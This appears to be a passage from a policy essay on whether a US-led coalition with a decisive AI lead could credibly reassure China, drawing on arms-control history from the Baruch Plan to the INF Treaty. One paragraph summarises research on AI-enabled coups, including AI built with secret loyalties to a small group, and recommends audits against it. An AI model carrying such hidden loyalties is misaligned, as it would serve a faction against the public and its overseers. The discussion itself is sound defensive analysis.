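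These cases do not show that no government will trust an American promise. Iran signed its deal four years after Qaddafi's death. Autocracies also break their word. Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up its Soviet nuclear weapons, then invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. But Chinese leaders would be deciding whether to trust a democratic coalition or keep resisting it, not choosing between it and an autocratic one, so Russia's worse record would matter little.

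Pauly suspects that democracies may find it harder to give believable assurances because power passes between parties that want different things. Recent American conduct has not helped. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, mentions the "overseas raids and threats of land grabs" of Trump's first year back in office. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, attacks Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while handing more power to a government that acts this way. Its tone is hostile, but the objection is relevant because an offer that relies on the leader's good character is convincing only if the leader behaves well.

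Elections also make Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference in particular harder to believe, because Chinese leaders would have to trust future governments as well as the one that made it. An American president with no interest in Chinese democracy could sincerely make the promise, and the next president could take up Amodei's programme.

### Who could hold the leader to its word

The coalition's other members have some power over the United States. Dutch, Japanese, Taiwanese and South Korean companies supply machines, materials and chips that American AI companies need. If Washington broke a promise to China, their governments could in principle withhold these supplies. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group meant to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to finished chips. It includes Japan, South Korea and Britain, which could use it to coordinate such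 a response.

Such promises probably wouldn't be believed, because America's allies would have little leverage to enforce them. Japan and South Korea depend on American troops for their defence, and Taiwan relies on American weapons and support. Pressure over chips has usually come from the United States, as in the MATCH Act's plan to apply American controls to foreign companies. The allies' leverage would also weaken with time. If they withheld new chips, the millions already in American data centres would keep running, and a country with a decisive lead might learn to make the chips it once had to import.

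Allies could also make the promise less believable. Pauly warns that a target will not concede to one country if it expects another, which he calls a spoiler, to punish it anyway. Israel was a potential spoiler in the Iran talks. A coalition's promise would have to cover governments that have their own disputes with Beijing, such as Japan's. China would need to trust every member that had its own powerful AI. If only the United States had one, China would need to trust fewer governments, but the allies would have even less leverage over Washington.

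Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica in January 2026. Neither is a democracy, so the coalition Washington is actually building does not require its members to be democracies. This might reassure Beijing that the United States can accept autocracies, but Chinese officials might also infer that it tolerates only those that follow its lead.

Congress could bind a president more firmly by approving a treaty or writing the promise into law. But legislators can also prevent a president from keeping a promise. After Russia interfered in the 2016 election, Congress restricted the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia. From 2009 to 2019, the US Treasury sanctioned twice as many people, companies, ships and aircraft as it released from sanctions. If members of Congress compete to be tough on China, they might stop an attack nobody had debated but also block delivery of the chips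 promised to Beijing.

Courts are an even weaker check because American judges rarely interfere in foreign policy, though they do matter in domestic disputes. In February 2026 the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The government then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

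The dispute showed that a company could resist the government and get a hearing. But foreigners would have gained little from Anthropic's ban on surveillance of Americans. Amodei's general rule has the same limit. He would let democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he would restrict some tools at home but considers them legitimate against autocracies abroad. A state could therefore respect all of its own citizens' rights and still break its promises to China.

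Amodei does not assume that the domestic checks will hold. In his January essay he ranks the AI-capable democracies second only to the Chinese Communist Party among those who might misuse AI to seize power. He worries that AI would let a few people act without the soldiers and officials who can now refuse illegal orders, and says the safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. In June he proposed that courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, should oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps with judges able to switch them off.

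In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways a small group could use AI to take power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal to them personally. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI that others come to depend on. Or a few people could have sole access to AI abilities useful in a coup, such as the best hacking or military planning. They recommend independent audits for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to powerful AI, so that none has a monopoly.

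Their argument matters for the promise to China because a group that seized power would inherit the lead and might ignore its predecessors' commitments. A large lead held by one company or one government project would also make it easier for a small group to gain sole access. Spreading access would lower the risk of a coup, but it would give thieves more places to steal from, and Amodei wants to protect models more tightly. Nobody has seen an AI-enabled coup, so any estimate of its likelihood is a guess. Even if Chinese leaders thought a coup unlikely, they could still prefer a guarantee that would survive a change of government in Washington.

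### Guarantees and their price

The coalition could deliver some of the benefits before China made its main concessions. A medicine is a good benefit to deliver early, because nobody can take back the knowledge of how to make it. Access to a model running in an American data centre is less suitable, because the owner can quickly cut it off. Chips fall in between, since China would keep those it had received but could not be sure of getting more. They would also strengthen China's AI and so reduce the coalition's lead. Delivering benefits early would not remove the fear of punishment, since China could receive a cure for cancer and still worry that the coalition would later use its military superiority.

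Pauly suggests putting time limits on sanctions, so that relief comes automatically and no politician has to vote to reward an adversary. The coalition could set its chip controls to lapse once inspectors confirmed that China had kept its side of the deal for, say, two years. Washington would lose leverage unless it renewed the controls, and a hostile Congress could still pass new ones.

Pauly thinks threats are most reassuring when they lose their force as soon as the target complies. One of his examples is the American tariff of 1890 on Hawaiian sugar. The tariff would disappear if the United States annexed Hawaii, because the islands would no longer be a foreign market. Amodei's coalition works similarly, because a country that joins is no longer shut out of the chip supply. But Hawaii escaped the tariff by losing its independence, and Chinese leaders might fear a similar loss if China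 joined the coalition.

Shared control of compute would limit what the leader could do next. The two sides could put chips in jointly guarded data centres and require both governments to approve any large training run. This would do little to limit the leader unless it committed most of its compute. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China. On that estimate, if the United States put three of its nine units under joint control, it would still have six to China's one. It would have to put in eight to leave the two sides equal outside the shared centres. It would also lose the freedom to train a new model quickly in an emergency, and Chinese staff might learn how American systems worked.

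Mutual inspection requires giving up less compute but more secrecy. Chinese inspectors would need to visit American laboratories and data centres to check, for instance, that nobody was training a model the coalition had promised not to build. They could not know a future president's intentions, but they might detect preparations to break a promise in time for China to respond.

China would also have reasons to fear inspectors. Using captured recordings, Pauly found that in the 1990s Saddam Hussein admitted only what he thought his enemies already knew about his weapons programmes, because revealing more might bring further demands. A Chinese list of hidden data centres could also become a list of targets. Britain and the United States eased this fear in Libya by showing Qaddafi how much they already knew about his nuclear suppliers. The coalition could show China what it knows before asking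 it to declare its chips, but this would risk exposing the coalition's spies and methods.

The strongest guarantee would leave China able to hurt the coalition badly if the coalition broke its promise. China already has nuclear weapons, so the coalition would have to avoid making them useless. Amodei thinks powerful AI might find and strike submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. The coalition would have to forgo these abilities and perhaps limit its missile defences. Pauly makes a related argument in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* that limits on conventional forces can reassure an enemy and make deterrence more stable.

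The leader would give up more with this guarantee than with any of the others. American cities would remain exposed to Chinese missiles, and the coalition could no longer force China to accept terms, which was a large part of the reason for seeking a decisive lead. The guarantee conflicts with Amodei's wish for democracies to "match and outclass" autocracies militarily, though less with his wish to defend democracies. It would also be hard to verify, because software that tracks whales or fishing boats might help to track submarines, and a model that had learned to track submarines could be stored until someone wanted to use it. China would probably ask for more than a promise, such as the right to build more submarines and mobile missiles, and the coalition would have to accept a larger Chinese arsenal.

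## What happened when states negotiated arms limits from superiority

No country has yet bargained from a decisive lead in AI, so the nearest evidence comes from weapons negotiations. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls the American handling of nuclear weapons "the only path that's been shown to work", and he thinks this history supports building a lead first. But the United States reached no agreement during its four-year nuclear monopoly, and the superpowers signed a later treaty only once they were roughly equal.

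John D. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes between arms control meant to get rid of weapons, to make a first strike less tempting, and to keep an advantage over a dangerous rival. Proposals to secure an AI lead before negotiating aim mostly to keep an advantage, and it is hard to see why a weaker country would sign an agreement meant to keep it weak. Maurer describes a few ways this can happen. The stronger side may trick the weaker one, or the weaker side's leader may need a success at home. Each side may also gain a different kind of advantage, or the two may disagree about who will benefit in the long run.

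### The Baruch Plan: an offer from a monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The American lead was 49 months when measured the way analysts measure a lead in AI, about twice as long as the lead Aschenbrenner wants.

In March 1946 a group of experts that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote a plan for the State Department under which a United Nations authority would control the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would have a head start if the arrangement collapsed. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the United States would hand over its plants in stages, but the plan left open what would happen to its existing bombs.

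The financier Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations, made it tougher. Under his version, no country could veto the punishment of violators, which might include atomic attack. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything important. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could learn what the Soviet Union had and then abandon the process without losing much. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained at the time that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the United States wanted to learn about both before deciding whether to keep negotiating.

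Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and, within three months, destroy all existing ones, which only the United States had.

*The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, examines documents from Stalin's files. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but he wanted it under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Holloway warns that this does not mean Stalin thought an agreement possible or desirable. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and a reasonable-sounding alternative helped him deny Washington any political gain from its atomic monopoly. In December ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals,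 and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

Neither the American nor the Soviet government had a clear view of the American nuclear lead. The United States kept the size of its arsenal secret, and even in 1947 it had fewer than 20 bombs. American officials misjudged how long their monopoly would last. Two science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But in 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, was still comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet test surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners.

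The United States gave up nothing while it led in atomic weapons. Many officials thought the country needed the bomb because its reduced army could not stop a Soviet invasion of western Europe. But the bomb brought little diplomatic leverage. Secretary of State James Byrnes first took a hard line with the Soviets, then turned to cooperation in late 1945 after he found that the bomb was not helping him in talks.

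A fairer offer might have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan faced more than enough obstacles to make it fail, including Stalin's determination to have his own bomb and his refusal to admit foreign inspectors. They suggest it could have succeeded only in very different circumstances, such as if the Soviet Union had accepted junior status or if the two powers had been equal enough to make matching concessions. The case shows that a long lead is not enough to make a rival accept arms limits. Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that fewer than 20 bombs were not a decisive lead against the Soviet army.

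### The Washington Naval Treaty: ships for bases

When the United States hosted a conference of naval powers in Washington in November 1921, it was building a fleet that could have overtaken Britain's, and its shipyards could far outbuild Japan's. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, some of them unfinished, if Britain and Japan made cuts too.

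Under the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, the United States could have ten tons of battleship for every six of Japan's. The Japanese navy had wanted seven. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's messages to its delegates, so Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes knew that Japan would settle for six.

In return, the United States promised Japan that it would not fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which, as Maurer notes, gave Japan a substantial advantage in Northeast Asia. Without well-defended harbours nearby, an American fleet would have had trouble fighting close to Japan. Both countries were safer in their own waters, even though their fleets were unequal.

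Much of the American lead was in ships that had not yet been built. Congress was reluctant to pay for them, so Hughes was partly trading away ships the United States might never have finished. But Japanese leaders could not count on Congress to withhold the money, and they could not afford an unlimited race if it funded the ships.

The treaty needed no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could reveal a violation in time. The same governments failed to agree limits on aircraft or armies. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly, so checking compliance would have required inspections on site. The British Admiralty feared inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had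 dwindled, and American officials did not want Japan to learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

The limits held back battleship building for over a decade, until Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. Aschenbrenner mentions the treaty in a footnote as a case in which limits made a fast-changing situation less stable. This is partly right, because the treaty pushed navies towards newer weapons. Japan turned an unfinished battlecruiser, the *Akagi*, into an aircraft carrier and later used it in the attack on Pearl Harbor. But navies would probably have built carriers anyway, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the end of the limits to political changes in Germany and Japan. The treaty also supports the lead-first approach more than Aschenbrenner allows, since the country with the greater capacity got a ratio in its favour, although it made a concession that mattered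 to Japan in return.

### SALT I: one lead kept and another traded

At the end of the 1960s the United States was about five years ahead in missiles that could send several warheads to separate targets. It first tested them in 1968 and deployed them in 1970, while the Soviet Union tested its own in 1973 and began deploying them around 1975. Both governments knew the United States was ahead when the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969.

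In 1970, each side proposed a ban on missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads, on terms the other was likely to reject. The American proposal would have stopped tests and deployment but required inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviet proposal would have banned production and deployment but allowed tests, which would have let Soviet engineers catch up. The SALT I agreements of May 1972 therefore froze the number of missile launchers for five years without limiting the warheads on each missile. The agreements let the Soviet Union keep more launchers, which American officials accepted partly because their own missiles carried more warheads.

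That advantage soon shrank. The largest Soviet missile could carry ten warheads, while the American Minuteman III carried three. By the late 1970s, many American strategists feared that the Soviet Union could destroy most of their land-based missiles in a first strike. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser during the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world full of multiple-warhead missiles. A ban on testing them might have left the United States safer, and it could have watched for tests from outside the Soviet Union, but nobody knows whether Moscow would have agreed.

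The United States also expected to lead in missile defence, but there it accepted a limit. Maurer describes how Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, hoped to use American electronics and computing to build a twelve-site system far better than the Soviet one. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over paying for the first phase, and the vice-president broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not fund the whole system soon, so they tried to limit the Soviet Union to the few sites that Congress would allow. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites for each side, and the Soviets immediately agreed in principle.

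Laird and Packard regretted the offer once Congress seemed willing to pay for more. In 1971 the United States demanded four sites for every Soviet one, then lowered its demand to two. For most of a year Soviet negotiators insisted on equality, until Nixon and Kissinger concluded that the Soviets would accept nothing else. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each country two sites, which they later cut to one. It still permitted research, and American officials who wanted to keep their options open insisted on a clause that let either country withdraw. The United States withdrew under that clause thirty years later to build new defences.

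In 1964, when the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, it proposed that both freeze their forces, but the talks failed. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers and was willing to accept a freeze. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to spy satellites, which by then let each side count the other's missile silos without inspectors. Rough equality probably also helped, since a freeze in 1964 would have kept the Soviet Union far behind. A freeze on AI now would similarly keep China behind.

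### The INF Treaty: building missiles in order to remove them

NATO began negotiating over missiles in Europe from a weaker position. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of western Europe, and NATO had no comparable land-based missile there. In December 1979 NATO members decided to deploy 572 American missiles from 1983 and to offer talks on limiting such weapons in the meantime. Two years later President Ronald Reagan proposed that neither side have any. The Soviet Union refused to scrap missiles it had already deployed in exchange for the cancellation of planned ones, and it walked out of the talks in November 1983 as the American missiles began to arrive.

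Talks resumed in March 1985, just after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

These terms were close to what Moscow had refused in 1981. NATO's missiles gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to want them gone, since some could hit Soviet territory within minutes. But Soviet negotiators still refused zero after the missiles arrived, and accepted it only once Gorbachev had taken over and begun looking for ways to reduce the cost and danger of the arms race.

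People still argue about how much the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence research programme Reagan announced in 1983, contributed to the treaty. Its admirers say it convinced Soviet leaders that they could not afford another technological race, while sceptics say it delayed the treaty. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev refused any agreement that did not confine the research to laboratories. Reagan rejected this condition, and the meeting failed. Four months later Gorbachev dropped the condition for intermediate-range missiles, and he then signed a treaty that did not restrict the programme. This order of events fits the sceptics' view better, at least for this treaty, although fear of American technology may have strengthened Gorbachev's general wish to end the arms race. Maurer mentions another possible reason for Gorbachev's concessions, which is that he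 wanted political credit at home.

Inspection was another obstacle, because the missiles were small and mobile and satellites could not reliably count them. The United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. According to Coe and Vaynman, the negotiators solved this by narrowing access. The Americans proposed inspecting one production facility, using a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving it was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence, which inspectors could expose without weakening the country.

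NATO's approach resembled the lead-first strategy in that it used new weapons to gain leverage, but NATO members offered to limit those weapons before deploying any. Amodei, by contrast, would keep the chip controls whatever China agreed to.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: a bargain with countries that had no bomb

The nuclear bargain that Aschenbrenner admires began in December 1953, when President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in his "Atoms for Peace" speech that countries with nuclear material give some of it to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, and the United States helped many countries build research reactors.

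The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made this help part of an exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty was openly unequal, but most countries eventually joined. Many of those that could have built a bomb, such as West Germany and Japan, also had American military protection. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons.

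The nuclear powers gave up little, and the world's stockpile grew from under 40,000 warheads in 1968 to about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Sharing civilian technology also helped India carry out its first nuclear test, in 1974, with plutonium made in a reactor from Canada that used American heavy water.

The United States did not impose the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on the Soviet Union. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the two superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. China, which had tested a bomb in 1964, was much weaker than either superpower, yet it denounced the treaty as unfair and did not join until 1992. It joined as a recognised nuclear power and kept its arsenal. If AI followed this model, Washington and Beijing would first settle what each could have and then work together to keep dangerous systems away from everyone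 else.

| Negotiation | Size of the lead | Did both sides know it? | Main offer | Weaker side's response | What the stronger side gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | 49 months, with a monopoly | Only roughly | International control, with American disarmament late in the process | Refused; tested a bomb in 1949 | Nothing |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Much greater capacity to build ships | Yes, but not whether Congress would pay | A 10-to-6 ratio and no new Pacific fortifications | Accepted; gave notice in 1934 | Battleships and fortified bases |
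| SALT I: multiple warheads | About five years | Yes | A ban with inspections on Soviet soil | Refused; deployed its own around 1975 | Nothing |
| SALT I: missile defence | An expected lead in electronics and computing | Uncertain | Equal, small numbers of sites | Accepted | A larger system |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | None at first; NATO was behind in this class | Yes | No such missiles on either side | Walked out in 1983; accepted in 1987 | 846 missiles |
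| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nuclear weapons against none | Yes | Civilian technology and a promise to negotiate disarmament | Most countries joined; a few built bombs | Little |

### Why inspection could matter more than the lead

How much each side could see helps explain some of these results. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, an arms limit works only if each side can detect the other's cheating without learning enough to gain a military advantage.

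Consider a country that could cheat in secret. In each period its programme has a chance λ of succeeding. If it fails, the other side has a chance τ of detecting the attempt. Cheating costs k, and success is worth G. The most that the other side can offer as a reward for keeping the deal is S. If we ignore the small discount for payoffs that come later, the country can be trusted when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

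The left side is what a cheating state expects to lose, since the deal ends if it succeeds or gets caught, and the right side is what it expects to gain. As an invented example, suppose λ is 0.1, k is 1, S is 20 and G is 100. The expected gain is then 9 points, so its rival needs at least a 39 per cent chance of detecting a failed attempt. If success is worth 150 points instead, the rival needs a 67 per cent chance. The example shows why a weapon that could quickly change the balance of power needs closer inspection.

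Closer inspection may also reveal where bases are or how weak an army has become. If inspectors could reach 67 per cent only by learning enough to make an attack attractive, the two countries could not agree on any level of inspection. Agreement is probably harder when the inspecting country is dominant, because it can do more with what it learns.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's most lopsided example. The United States had overwhelming military superiority and wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Getting that proof required inspectors to enter his palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. The same office protected Saddam. The CIA was trying to help his opponents overthrow him and had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing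 inspectors. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. Chinese leaders who expected a coalition to undermine their government would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out of their data centres.

After the First World War, the Allies limited Germany's armed forces without accepting the same limits themselves. They could impose these terms only because Germany had lost the war. Their inspectors checked factories closely, and even French officials admitted that the system had worked. But the Allies withdrew it during the 1920s, and Germany rearmed openly in the 1930s.

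### How far this applies to AI

Five negotiations are too few to establish a rule. The United States took part in all of them, and the Soviet Union was the main rival in three, so the outcomes may reflect those countries as much as arms control in general. The list also leaves out limits that governments considered but never proposed. Most importantly, the stronger side did not have a decisive lead in any of the negotiations between major powers. Supporters of building a lead first can therefore argue that nobody has tried this approach with an advantage as large as superintelligence might bring.

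Zaidi and Dafoe describe several ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. Extra warheads are worth less once a country can survive an attack and retaliate, but AI has no obvious point at which more stops being useful. This would make it harder for a leading country to decide it had enough, and for a trailing one to settle for less.

Private companies also do most of the work on AI. In 1921 and 1969 the United States was more willing to accept arms limits because Congress was reluctant to pay for the weapons. Congress does not have to pay for most American AI data centres, because companies build them for profit. AI development therefore lacks a similar restraint unless investors lose interest or the government steps in.

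The danger of AI is harder to demonstrate than that of the atomic bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the world had seen two cities destroyed before the Baruch Plan, and even that did not produce an agreement. The hacks of July 2026 gave governments a real event to discuss, but the damage was tiny in comparison. However, a bomb cannot start acting on its own, so the fear of losing control played little part in any of the five cases. With AI, that fear might lead both governments to limit their own systems.

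Software is also much easier to hide than a battleship. Coe and Vaynman make this point about cyber weapons, which are hard to limit because they resemble civilian programs. Large collections of chips are easier to find, but inspectors would have to go inside to learn how people were using them, as with aircraft factories between the wars. Each side would worry about exposing its secrets, though perhaps not equally. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky for a country with a free press, especially when the sites belong to civilian companies and hold few military secrets. If American companies could protect their models from theft, the United States might be able to let inspectors in first, instead of asking its rival to do so as Baruch did in 1946.
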